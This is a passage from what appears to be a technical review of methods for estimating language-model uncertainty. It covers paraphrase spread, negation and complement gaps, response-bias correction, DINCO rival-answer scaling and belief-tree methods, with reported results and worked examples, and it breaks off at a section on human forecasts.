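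In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3 whether Jay-Z will turn 60 before the much younger Kendrick Lamar. The model answered "no" with a probability of 92%, but two of four rewordings produced "yes", which lowered the confidence score to 0.50. Across five GPT and PaLM models and four question sets, the method roughly halved the calibration error. The improvement can't be credited to rewording alone, because the method could also change the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are), and a higher temperature also reduced the error. In both studies, the benefit levelled off at around five rewordings.

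### Four kinds of rewording

Yang and colleagues also tested the setting their theoretical argument assumed, in which a model always gives its most probable answer. They used three small open-weight models, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2, on multiple-choice science questions. Each model reworded the questions itself by replacing words with synonyms, changing the sentence structure, paraphrasing more freely, or adding context. The researchers drew ten rewordings per question, took the most common answer as the prediction, and used its share of the answers as the confidence.

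The main baseline gives every answer to the original question a confidence of 100%. It is very easy to beat, because a constant score always has an AUROC of 0.5. Its calibration error equals the model's error rate, which was 0.258 for Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions.

The model's own token probabilities are a stronger baseline, with an AUROC of 0.741 on the same questions, compared with 0.847 for expanded wordings. However, expanded wordings lowered accuracy from 0.742 to 0.602, because the prediction became the most common answer across the rewordings instead of the answer to the original question. The two AUROCs are therefore based on different sets of errors.

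This can raise the AUROC without making the original errors any easier to detect. Take 100 questions, of which the model gets 26 wrong in their original wording, and suppose that rewording ranks those 26 errors no better than token probabilities do. Suppose it also garbles 14 other questions so badly that the model's answers scatter and the most common one is wrong. If all 14 get higher uncertainty scores than every right answer, the AUROC over the 40 errors is

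$$\frac{26 \times 0.741 + 14 \times 1}{40} \approx 0.83.$$

That would account for most of the reported gain, even though the method would be better only at detecting errors that rewording caused. Yang and colleagues do not show that this happened, but they suggest that some rewordings may have destroyed the question's meaning.

The results for rewording are less favourable on the Brier score, which takes accuracy into account. Yang and colleagues add up the squared errors over all the answer options, so their scores run from 0 to 2. Mistral-7B scored 0.503 with token probabilities and 0.509 with expanded wordings. Token probabilities had the better Brier score in seven of the nine comparisons, even though the researchers picked the best of the four rewording styles for each.

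A user can avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the answer to the original question and using the rewordings only to score it, as Zhang et al. and Gao et al. do.

Yang and colleagues also let the models sample their answers at random, so that repeating the same question could produce different answers. On ARC-Challenge, rewording raised Mistral-7B's AUROC from 0.600 to as much as 0.864. But for the larger Llama 2 model, which dates from the same period, repeating the original question gave a higher AUROC than any of the four rewording styles on all three question sets.

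### The same number of calls

To compare paraphrasing fairly with repeated sampling, Cox and colleagues gave both methods the same number of calls to GPT-3.5. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions. They divided 12 calls per question between one and six wordings and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows the AUROC for semantic entropy and for embedding variance, which represents each answer as a vector.

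| Wordings × runs | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | TriviaQA, embedding variance | Natural Questions, semantic entropy | Natural Questions, embedding variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 0.801 | 0.835 | 0.611 | 0.692 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.812 | 0.850 | 0.611 | 0.702 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.821 | 0.864 | 0.626 | 0.708 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.831 | 0.874 | 0.624 | 0.711 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.820 | 0.864 | 0.633 | 0.720 |

On TriviaQA, using four wordings of each question instead of one raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.030 and that of embedding variance by 0.039. On Natural Questions, the gains were only 0.013 and 0.019. Rewording could also reduce the number of calls needed. With embedding variance on TriviaQA, six calls spread over six wordings reached an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.835 for 12 calls with one wording.

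This is the cleanest evidence that rewording adds something to repetition, but it does not show that disagreement between wordings is a better sign of ignorance than disagreement within a wording. Cox and colleagues also scored the variance between wordings and the variance within them separately. With four wordings on TriviaQA, the variance between wordings had an AUROC of 0.870 and the variance within them had 0.869. With two wordings, the variance within wordings did slightly better, at 0.849 against 0.834. Because each wording was run only a few times, the variance between wordings also includes a good deal of sampling variance. The benefit seems to come from collecting answers under several wordings, and the variance within wordings is then about as informative as the variance between them.

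The comparison is also limited because the baseline repeated one randomly chosen rewording instead of the original question. If rewording makes some questions less clear, repeating the original might work better than this baseline, and the gain would be smaller.

### Base and chat models

Cox and colleagues ran the same comparison on two versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The base version was trained only to predict text, while the chat version was trained further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. With embedding variance and 12 calls, using six wordings instead of one barely improved the base model's AUROC, which rose from 0.875 to 0.881 on TriviaQA and from 0.778 to 0.779 on Natural Questions. The chat model's AUROC improved much more, from 0.792 to 0.836 on TriviaQA and from 0.681 to 0.731 on Natural Questions.

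A likely reason is that training on ratings concentrates a model's answers. If a chat model gives the same answer nearly every time, repeating the prompt reveals little about its uncertainty, but rewording the prompt can bring out other answers. If so, rewording recovers some, but not all, of the information about uncertainty that repeated sampling loses after chat training. Disagreement among the chat model's answers to six wordings still ranked its errors less well than disagreement among the base model's answers to one wording.

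This matters because most people use chat models. But GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are old and far weaker than current models, and developers have since changed how they train models after pretraining. The gain could now be larger or smaller.

### Rewordings that change the question

Another possible explanation for the gain is that some rewordings change the question's meaning. Suppose the question is "Who was the first president?" and one rewording specifies the United States while another specifies France. A model that knows both answers would give a different one for each rewording. If the reference answer names only one country's president, graders will mark some of the model's answers wrong. Disagreement would then predict errors caused by the question's ambiguity rather than by a gap in the model's knowledge.

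Even the published examples contain such changes. One of Gao and colleagues' four rewordings asks whether it is *possible* that Jay-Z will turn 60 first, which is a weaker claim than the original. Yang and colleagues expand the question "What part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food?", for which the right option is saliva in the mouth. Their expanded version adds a mention of enzyme secretion, and "enzymes" appears in two of the wrong options.

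Rewording a question can also change its difficulty without changing its meaning. Zhang and colleagues' rewordings include "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?" This is a faithful paraphrase, but it gives the model the definition of a prime number. If the model does better on such a version, the disagreement between its answers may only show that one wording is easier.

Researchers use several methods to guard against rewordings that change a question's meaning. Gao and colleagues give less weight to rewordings that are less similar to the original. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022) trained a paraphrase detector, ranked the rewordings by its scores and kept the top six. *CQC-RAG* (Sun, Liu and Shao, 2026) tells the rewriting model to leave every named entity unchanged. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) removes questions shorter than ten words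 before rewording, because small changes can easily alter their meaning.

Choi also showed the paraphrasing models the answer options and the correct answer, to keep the paraphrases close to the original question. This may prevent some errors, but it could also add hints about the answer. Yang and colleagues hid the options from the paraphrasing model to avoid this bias.

Most of these filters are automatic, so it matters whether people agree with them. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three graduate students judged each of 500 pairs of original and reworded questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Their judgments broadly matched those of language models, which supports using a model as a filter. For *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024), Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger collected 7,782 paraphrases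 written by people and validated them all by hand. For example, they rejected a version in which two skateboarders re-wax their boards, because in the original they adjust their wheels.

None of these filters tests whether a rewording is harder to answer than the original question. Comparing accuracy on the two is a simple way to check. The drop of 0.14 for Mistral-7B is a clear warning that expanding a question can make it harder. Cox and colleagues report that rewording did not reduce accuracy, but their baseline was itself a rewording, so they could not have detected a loss that affected all rewordings equally. They also don't describe any step for removing paraphrases that changed the meaning.

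Another of their results weakens this rival explanation. They tried adding irrelevant characters to the question and varying the system message, the general instruction that precedes it. Neither changes the question's meaning, and both improved the AUROC without reducing accuracy, so at least part of the benefit of varying a prompt does not depend on changing that meaning. Paraphrasing helped more than either, and the extra gain could come from more varied wording or from changes in meaning.

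### Consistent and wrong

Even with perfect paraphrases, a model's overall consistency says little about how well disagreement predicts its errors. Srikanth and colleagues define paraphrastic consistency as the probability that a model is either right on both of two wordings of a problem or wrong on both. If $\theta$ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, then

$$P_C = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\theta(1-\theta)\big],$$

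where the average is over problems.

A model with 80% accuracy on yes/no problems might get every wording right on 80% of the problems and every wording wrong on the rest. Consistency is then 1, and with no disagreement on any problem, disagreement cannot be used to identify the errors, so the AUROC is 0.5. Or the model might get 80% of the wordings right on every problem. Consistency is then 0.68, the lowest possible value at this accuracy, but every problem shows the same amount of disagreement, so the AUROC is again 0.5.

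Disagreement is useful when errors are concentrated in problems with mixed results. If the model answers every wording of six problems correctly and half the wordings of the other four, its accuracy is still 80%. The mixed problems contain all the errors but only a quarter of the right answers, so the AUROC is 0.875. Consistency is 0.8, which is between its values in the two cases where disagreement is useless.

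Comparisons between models also show that a more consistent model can be less accurate. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* scored consistency and accuracy separately for GPT-3 and the OPT family of models on TruthfulQA, where a model could repeat the same misconception under every wording. Choi did the same for ten later models, using three wordings of each question and eight orders of the answer options. Mistral-7B answered 34% of the mathematics questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 74%. Yet Mistral's accuracy varied less between wordings of the same question, with an average standard deviation of about 0.15 against 0.26 for Llama.

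Training can make a model more consistent but less accurate. Choi trained Llama-3.1-8B to rephrase each question for itself and check that its answer stayed the same. On the mathematics questions, the standard deviation fell from about 0.26 to 0.20, but accuracy also fell, from 0.738 to 0.685. Training models to answer paraphrases alike may remove the disagreement that would have revealed some of their errors.

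Disagreement between wordings persisted in 2025, at least in small models. Choi's initial filters left 31,610 questions. On about a third of them, Llama-3.1-8B was right under all eight option orders for at least one of the three wordings but not for all three. A wording failed if the model missed under even one order, so some of the inconsistency comes from the order of the options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied much less on the general knowledge questions in this group, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 against 0.22 for Llama. Part of the difference comes from selection, because Choi had kept the questions on which Llama was inconsistent.

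### Tests on newer models

Evidence that rewording improves uncertainty scores is weaker for models from 2025 and 2026. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on five multiple-choice datasets with six options per question. Conformal prediction returns a set of options for each question instead of one answer. It uses questions with known answers to choose a score cutoff so that a target share of the sets, here 90%, contain the right option. A score that better separates right options from wrong ones produces smaller sets.

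Their method averages scores over six wordings and replaces the model's own probabilities with those of a probe trained to pick the right option. The researchers measured how much each part contributes. In the results below, they chose the cutoff on original questions and tested it on reworded ones.

| Source of the score | Wordings averaged | Sets with the right option | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
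| Model's own probabilities | 1 | 91.4% | 2.89 |
| Model's own probabilities | 6 | 86.1% | 2.04 |
| Probe trained on original questions | 1 | 89.6% | 1.37 |
| Probe trained on originals and rewordings | 1 | 90.0% | 1.36 |
| Probe trained on originals and rewordings | 6 | 89.8% | 1.33 |

The probe accounts for nearly all of the improvement. With the same probe, averaging six wordings reduced the average set from 1.36 options to 1.33. It also made the sets more stable, with 16% fewer options entering or leaving after rewording. The sets made by averaging the model's own probabilities missed the 90% target for including the right answer, so the seemingly much larger benefit of averaging there may come from leaving out the right answer more often.

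A fairer comparison uses the same kind of wording to choose and test the cutoff, which kept both methods close to the target. When both steps used original questions, the average set across the five datasets had 2.27 options with the original wording alone and 2.39 with probabilities averaged over paraphrases. When the researchers reworded every question first, the average set had 2.47 options with the single rewording and 2.45 with averaging. Averaging was therefore slightly better than using one rewording, but worse than using the original question. This adds to the doubt about Cox and colleagues' baseline, which was also a single rewording.

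These results are only indirect evidence about paraphrase spread, because Xin and colleagues average probabilities instead of measuring how much they vary, and report set sizes instead of AUROC. Their models are also small. On the general knowledge benchmark MMLU, the same comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-small also showed no gain from averaging.

Sun and colleagues found a more encouraging result in a related task, choosing between candidate answers. Their system retrieves documents, rewords the question several times and has a model judge each candidate answer under every wording. It prefers answers with a high average confidence and a low variance. Compared with the best earlier method that used several queries, it raised the share of answers that exactly matched the reference by 4.8 percentage points on TriviaQA and by 9.1 points on MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps of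 reasoning. However, each rewording also changes the ranking of the documents, so the model may read different evidence, and stable confidence therefore reflects the evidence as well as the wording. The system also picks the best of several answers, which is a different task from recognising when an answer is wrong.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran a test closer to Cox and colleagues' comparison, with 24 methods on GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models. Two of the methods, including Gao and colleagues', used the original question and four rewordings, while those based on repeated sampling used five answers to the original. No method was best across all models and datasets. In their summary, Wang and Zhang describe methods that compare candidate answers, and methods that combine several signals,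 as generally effective. They do not single out rewording there, so the advantage that Cox and colleagues measured on GPT-3.5 may not hold for newer models.

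## Negation and complement experiments on factual claims

Complement pairs can reveal a response bias that paraphrases don't. However, a gap between complements is harder to interpret than spread across paraphrases, because it can come from missing knowledge, a tendency to favor one answer, or a misreading of the word "not".

### Claims without known answers

Freedman and Toni measured complement gaps on 517 claims. They asked GPT-4o to write claims with a given chance of being true, from 10% to 90%, such as the claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. They deleted near-duplicates and claims that could not reasonably have a probability, then had GPT-4o write a negation of each remaining claim from examples. They used 117 claims to choose a prompt and the other 400 for the test, though they tested GPT-4o itself on only 100.

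They obtained probabilities in three main ways. The first asks the model directly for its confidence. The second adds an instruction to think step by step. In the third, the model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, then an argument for and against each of those. It rates the strength of all six arguments and of the claim, and a formula combines the ratings into one score. The table shows how often the sum of the probabilities of a claim and its negation differed from 100% by more than a given margin, averaged over seven models.

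| Method | Off by more than 5 points | More than 10 points | More than 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 86% | 72% | 64% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86% | 73% | 65% |
| Arguments for and against | 83% | 71% | 60% |

The prompting method mattered little on average, although arguments helped some models. For Llama 3, they cut the share of pairs whose probabilities summed to more than 10 points away from 100% from 94% to 72%. GPT-4o-mini did best with the direct prompt, at 53%. That prompt also encouraged models to give moderate probabilities when unsure, which should have made the gaps smaller, since 50% for a claim and 50% for its negation add up to 100%.

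Freedman and Toni wanted to know whether models can state the probability that an ideally rational and informed person would give. They found that large gaps were common in models from 2024, but they could not test whether the size of a gap predicts errors, because their claims have no truth labels. The shares also count totals above and below 100% alike, so they don't show whether the models leaned toward accepting or rejecting claims.

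### A habit of saying "yes" or "no"

People tend to agree with survey statements whatever the content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for the same tendency, using questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral question offered two options, such as "valid" or "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether it disagreed. On the English questions, GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version. It gave the equivalent answer, "no", 2,145 times when the question became "Is this clause valid?", an increase of 70%. All five models answered "no" more often in this version, with increases from 31% to 203%.

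Braun concludes that models lean toward "no" in English, whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement. The claim is well supported for disagreement, but for agreement it relies on a doubtful comparison. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" corresponds to choosing the first option in the neutral version, but Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option. Compared with the first option, "no" was less common in all five models. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times and answered "no" 1,476 times.

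Braun's English counts also allow a complement test. "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" have opposite correct answers, so the shares of "yes" should add up to 1. They add up to 1.26 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.20 for Mistral Small, 1.28 for Gemma 2, 1.30 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.98 for GPT-4o. Four of the five models said "yes" too often on these pairs. The models may reject a statement more readily in a yes/no question than in a choice between two options, yet still say "yes" too often when asked whether they disagree with it. Braun used only one phrasing of each version and found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

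*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* is better at isolating habit from ignorance, because each question supplies all the information needed to answer it. For example, one prompt states that Savir will probably be at a party and asks whether he might be there. The researchers compared accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes", $a_{\text{yes}}$, with accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "no", $a_{\text{no}}$. A complement pair contains one question of each kind. If every reply is "yes" or "no", the average gap is

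$$g = a_{\text{yes}} + (1 - a_{\text{no}}) - 1 = a_{\text{yes}} - a_{\text{no}},$$

which is exactly the bias score that the benchmark reports. Across 29 models it ran from −0.66 for the smallest Gemma 4 model to +0.84 for the smallest Qwen3 model, which said "yes" to nearly everything. It was +0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7. Only nine models got more than half of both kinds of question right. None of these gaps can come from missing facts about Savir.

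The wording of the negation also matters. Some questions asked whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", and others whether it was "not correct" or "not valid". The two groups were otherwise identical, but Sonnet 4.6 said "yes" to 23.5% of the first and 84.5% of the second. Choosing one wording over the other would therefore change its average complement gap by 0.61. "Is it not correct that...?" can be read as a rhetorical question that expects a "yes", so the difference isn't necessarily a failure of logic. It may also be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could.

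Small models also have trouble with plain negated statements. For *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo, Moon and Lim, 2025), GPT-4o inserted one "not" into each text, making true texts false and false texts true. Automatic checks and a review by the researchers left 1,950 pairs of original and negated texts. Llama-3-8B correctly judged 77% of the original answers to questions, but only 55% of the negated ones. Mistral-7B judged 1,200 negated answers, dialogue replies and summaries, half of them accurate. It correctly classified 578 of the 600 false ones but only 39 of the 600 accurate ones, because it rejected nearly all the negated texts.

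A model like that can produce a gap that predicts errors for an uninteresting reason. Suppose it gives every negated claim a probability of 0.05. For any original claim $A$ with a probability up to 0.95, the absolute gap is then

$$|g| = |p(A) + 0.05 - 1| = 0.95 - p(A).$$

A claim the model rates at 0.9 has a gap of 0.05, and a claim it rates at 0.5 has a gap of 0.45. The gap ranks claims in the same order as the model's plain confidence, so the two have the same AUROC. A researcher who reported only the gap's AUROC would not notice that the negated question had added nothing.

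Some measures would miss the incoherence of a model that rejects both a claim and its negation. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) counts a violation only when the two probabilities add up to more than 1, so a model that gives 0.1 to a claim and 0.05 to its negation has no violation. The paper therefore also reports the sum, which it calls the commitment score.

### The gap after a bias correction

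If part of the gap comes from a bias toward answering "yes" or "no", one can try to remove that bias and measure the gap that remains. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) estimates the bias from about 100 questions, with equal numbers of each correct answer. It averages the log probability the model gives to "yes" over these questions, does the same for "no", and subtracts each average from the corresponding log probability on new questions. On simple reading questions, this raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 59.0% to 87.9%. The version trained to follow instructions started at 86.6% and gained only 2.1 points. An older method, Batch Calibration, subtracts the average over a batch of questions without using correct answers, and it raised the base model's accuracy to 85.5%.

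Complement pairs suit this kind of correction because one answer in each pair should be "yes" and the other "no". A batch of whole pairs is therefore balanced, even if nobody knows which answer is which.

Subtracting the averages shifts the log-odds of "yes" by a constant. If the bias is also a constant shift in log-odds, the correction reduces every gap to zero. This loses no useful information, because such gaps only reflect how close each belief is to 0.5, which the corrected probabilities still show.

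After the average bias is subtracted, a gap remains only if the bias differs between questions. Suppose the bias toward "yes" averages 1 in log-odds, but is 1.4 for an unfamiliar question, where the model's underlying belief is 0.5, and 0.6 for a familiar one, where it is 0.95. The corrected gaps are about +0.20 and −0.04, so the unfamiliar question still has the larger gap. However, the sign of the gap now matters. A second unfamiliar question with a bias of 0.6 would have a corrected gap of about −0.20, and the usual absolute value would rank it level with the first, although its bias toward "yes" is much smaller.

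A cruder approach is to subtract the average gap from every gap. This keeps the signed gaps in the same order, so it cannot change their AUROC, but it can change the AUROC of the absolute gaps.

Researchers would have to estimate the correction again for each test. Bhatt and Ivanova applied corrections from one model to another in the same family, and from one prompt format to another. In each case, only about 10% of the attempts kept at least 80% of the benefit. They measured accuracy and the balance of answers, not complement gaps, so their results don't show whether the gap left after correction predicts errors. That depends on whether the bias is stronger where the model has less information.

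### Rivals in place of a negation

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, argue that a model becomes more confident in a claim because the claim appears in its prompt, a bias they call suggestibility. A model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to his being born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to 1990. The two answers aren't strictly irrational, because each prompt contains different information. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) similarly argues that the rules of probability alone do not force a model's reports on complement pairs to be consistent across separate calls. But anyone who wants to read these numbers as the model's beliefs needs them to be consistent.

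The DINCO method splits the complement into specific rival answers. For example, it treats "Kang was not born in 1980" as a long list of other birth years. If the list is complete and its members are mutually exclusive, the probabilities of the answer and all its rivals should add up to 1. Any excess over 1 is a complement gap, measured with many specific questions instead of a single negated one.

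Wang and Stengel-Eskin assume that suggestibility multiplies the model's underlying confidence in all these claims by the same factor $\beta$. Since the underlying confidences add up to 1, the stated ones add up to $\beta$, and dividing by the total recovers the original. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question and produces several rival answers. Where possible, the researchers use beam search, which follows several probable word sequences at once and so finds distinct answers efficiently.
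2. In separate prompts, the model rates the answer and each rival. The main experiments use P(True).
3. A small model that detects entailment and contradiction gives each rival a weight. The weight is low if the rival duplicates another one or doesn't contradict the answer.
4. If the answer's rating plus the weighted ratings of the rivals exceeds 1, the answer's rating is divided by that total.

A total below 1 leaves the confidence unchanged, because the list may simply have missed an answer that the model would have accepted.

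In one real example, Qwen3-8B answers "A gun" when asked what Carla keeps in her cello case in the James Bond film *The Living Daylights*.

| Claim | Model's rating | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gun (the answer) | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| A bomb | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A stash of drugs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A set of keys | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| A jar of spiders | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
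| A jar of pickled gherkins | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| A jar of pickles | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A jar of honey | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| A secret weapon | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A pair of binoculars | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The total is about 5.9, so the confidence in "A gun" falls from 1.00 to 1/5.9, or 0.17. The two jars of pickles count as roughly one rival answer, and "A secret weapon" adds almost nothing to the total because a gun is a secret weapon. The reference answer is "A machine gun", so the model was arguably right. Its score is low because it accepts almost any answer about what is in the case.

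Stronger models also express high confidence in mutually exclusive answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked GPT-4.1 how many years a mufti of Tunisia had served, then asked separately for its confidence in each whole number from 1 to 10. It gave 100% to eight of the numbers and 80% to the other two.

#### Totals on right and wrong answers

Before testing the full method, Wang and Stengel-Eskin checked whether totals are higher when the model is wrong. They had Qwen3-8B rate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. If a lack of knowledge makes the model more likely to accept any answer it is shown, totals should be higher on the questions it gets wrong. If the model can detect gaps in its knowledge, it should reject all the candidates, and totals should be lower. If its errors are confident misconceptions, it should accept one answer and reject the rest, as it does when it is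 right, so totals should be similar.

The mean and median totals were higher for wrong answers, which supports the first prediction. But some wrong answers had totals near zero, and many right answers had totals above 1, perhaps because they were lucky guesses. The same overall pattern appeared for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for the best models, and for claims in biographies. This is some of the most direct evidence that incoherence grows with ignorance. It also means that response bias and ignorance are not entirely separate causes of a gap, since the model's bias toward answering "yes" is stronger where it has less knowledge.

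#### Calibration and ranking

The final DINCO score is the average of two numbers, one of which is self-consistency. The model answers the question five more times, and self-consistency is the share of all six answers that match the main one. If all six were "A gun", the final score would be (1 + 0.17)/2, or about 0.58. If only three were, it would be about 0.33. The full method's results therefore don't measure the value of rivals alone, so the table separates the parts. It gives calibration error followed by AUROC.

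| Score | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), unscaled | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.409 / 0.617 |
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.149 / 0.819 | 0.263 / 0.800 | 0.098 / 0.773 |
| Self-consistency, 10 samples | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.170 / 0.748 |
| P(True), scaled by rivals | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.105 / 0.662 |
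| DINCO (scaled score and self-consistency) | 0.097 / 0.879 | 0.089 / 0.786 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

Scaling by rivals improved both measures for all three models compared with unscaled P(True). Some of the gain in AUROC probably comes from breaking ties, since Qwen3-8B gave many answers a confidence of 1 and the totals differ even among those. But on SimpleQA, the scaled score alone ranked errors less well than self-consistency. Averaging the two worked better than either, which suggests that they detect partly different errors.

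DINCO's calibration error was lower than that of the strongest baseline, the probability of the answer's text, by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA. Nearly all of the SimpleQA gain came from GPT-4.1, since the improvement for Gemini was only 0.010. On TriviaQA, DINCO was worse than this baseline for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a calibration error of 0.177 against 0.104. The baseline also had a slightly higher AUROC than DINCO for both models on SimpleQA.

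For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, DINCO with five rivals and five repeated answers also beat self-consistency with 100 samples. Increasing the samples from 10 to 100 barely improved self-consistency, so the rivals seem to help in a way that more repetition does not. DINCO needs 32% more computation than self-consistency with ten samples, because the model has to rate each rival after producing it, but self-consistency with 100 samples needs 7.6 times as much as DINCO. These results cover only one model and one set of questions.

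Two further results limit where the method is useful. Without the weights for overlapping rivals, the AUROC of the scaled score fell from 0.853 to 0.778, below that of unscaled P(True), so counting claims that are not really rivals was worse than counting none. When the researchers used only GPT-4.1's written output, including its stated confidences and a list of rivals it wrote on request, DINCO's AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.605, compared with 0.750 for self-consistency. DINCO was still better calibrated, but repeating the question would have been a better way for a user to find which answers to check.

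Like a literal complement check, this method fails to detect confident misconceptions, because a model that rejects every rival answer keeps its full confidence in the wrong one.

### Trusting claims that survive negation

Earlier methods used agreement under negation to decide which of a model's statements to rely on. In *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), the researchers asked GPT-3 to explain why a statement might be true and why it might be false. They then asked the model whether each explanation was true and whether its negation was true. They could form the negation by adding a phrase such as "It is wrong to say that". If the model called one true and the other false, they kept the explanation. If it gave both the same verdict, they asked for explanations of that explanation and repeated the test, down to a second level, and discarded branches that never passed.

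Each surviving explanation $E$ at the end of a branch received a weight,

$$w_E = \frac{p(\text{True} \mid E) - p(\text{True} \mid \neg E)}{p(\text{True} \mid E) + p(\text{True} \mid \neg E)}.$$

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a weight of 0.8, while 0.6 and 0.6 give zero. A solver then chose the combination of true and false labels that satisfied the most weight, and these labels determined the answer to the original question. On three sets of true/false questions about common sense and facts, accuracy was 72.5%, 69.5% and 85.2%, compared with 61.4%, 60.8% and 70.5% for self-consistency with the same model.

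The gain is large, but it's unclear how much of it comes from the negation check. Jung and colleagues removed or replaced other parts of the method one at a time, such as the way it generates explanations, but never ran it without the check. They also used GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, object that methods like this one trust the model's confidence without checking it. Their method also builds a tree of related claims, but it first measures how reliable the model's confidence is. On 120 labelled examples, the model gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 65% of true statements and 32% of false ones. If true and false statements are equally common, the probability that a statement rated that highly is true is 0.65/(0.65 + 0.32), or 0.67.

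Now suppose the model is just as confident in a claim that contradicts the statement. If the statement is true, the rival must be false. If the statement is false, the method gives the rival an even chance. The probability that the statement is true becomes

$$\frac{0.65 \times 0.32}{0.65 \times 0.32 + 0.32 \times (0.5 \times 0.65 + 0.5 \times 0.32)} \approx 0.57.$$

One contradiction therefore lowers the probability from 0.67 to 0.57. The reduction is modest because the model is so often confident about false claims that the rival claim could easily be the false one. DINCO would have halved the confidence from 1 to 0.5.

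With GPT-3.5, the belief tree had an AUROC of 0.791 on scientific statements, compared with 0.755 for the model's plain confidence and 0.774 for a method that compares the statement with 20 sampled responses. On a broader set of facts, the AUROC was 0.794 for the tree, 0.760 for plain confidence and 0.749 for the sampling method. On biographies, the sampling method scored higher than the tree, with 0.826 against 0.807.

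### Literal negation or a specific rival

A specific rival will probably work better than a negation because it is an ordinary affirmative statement, so the model doesn't have to interpret "not". It can also reveal errors that a negation misses. A model might accept both the statement that the cello case contains a gun and the statement that it contains a bomb, but still reject the statement that the case does not contain a gun. Its complement gap would then be zero.

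The literal negation covers every alternative in a single question, without a list that may be incomplete or a second model to check for overlap. It also accumulates less bias because fewer answers are added together. If a model adds 0.05 to every probability, a complement pair has a gap of 0.10, while the total over ten rival claims is 0.50 too high. Li and colleagues found such a difference for the commercial model Jev, whose probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels had a total that was 0.14 too high, compared with an average negation gap of 0.064. Jev gave slightly too much probability to each statement naming a single label, and these errors added up across the three labels.

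None of these studies compares how well a literal negation and specific rival claims predict errors on the same questions. DINCO's baselines do not include a negated claim. Hou and colleagues come closest, because they ran their method with one kind of related claim at a time. On scientific statements, the AUROC was 0.774 with specific corrections, such as a different freezing point for water, and 0.702 with general premises that support or contradict the statement, which was lower than plain confidence. But the general premises were not literal negations, and the method did not ask the model to rate the corrections. It took them from five sampled answers to a question about the statement and gave each a confidence of 1. The result for corrections therefore relies on what the model said when asked repeatedly, which is close to self-consistency.

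The same researchers also ran maieutic prompting, which does use literal negations, as a baseline on the scientific statements. It had an F1 score of 27.2, compared with 56.5 for the belief tree and 42.1 for plain confidence. F1 is high only if a method finds most of the false statements and raises few false alarms. Maieutic prompting and the belief tree differ in many other ways, so the gap in their scores is weak evidence about the effect of negation.

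Specific rival answers therefore have better evidence behind them so far than negations do, mainly because Wang and Stengel-Eskin checked their totals against correct answers, while Freedman and Toni could not check their gaps. The choice between the two exists only for questions with several possible answers, since the only rival to a claim such as "3691 is a prime number" is its negation.

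## Probability forecasts by people and by models

An uncertainty score that needs no answer key would be most useful for forecasts, such as whether a bill will pass next year, because researchers can't look up the answer as they can with a composer's date of death. Psychologists studied the coherence of people's probabilities before anyone tested language models, and their results suggest which checks are worth running.

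### Human judgments

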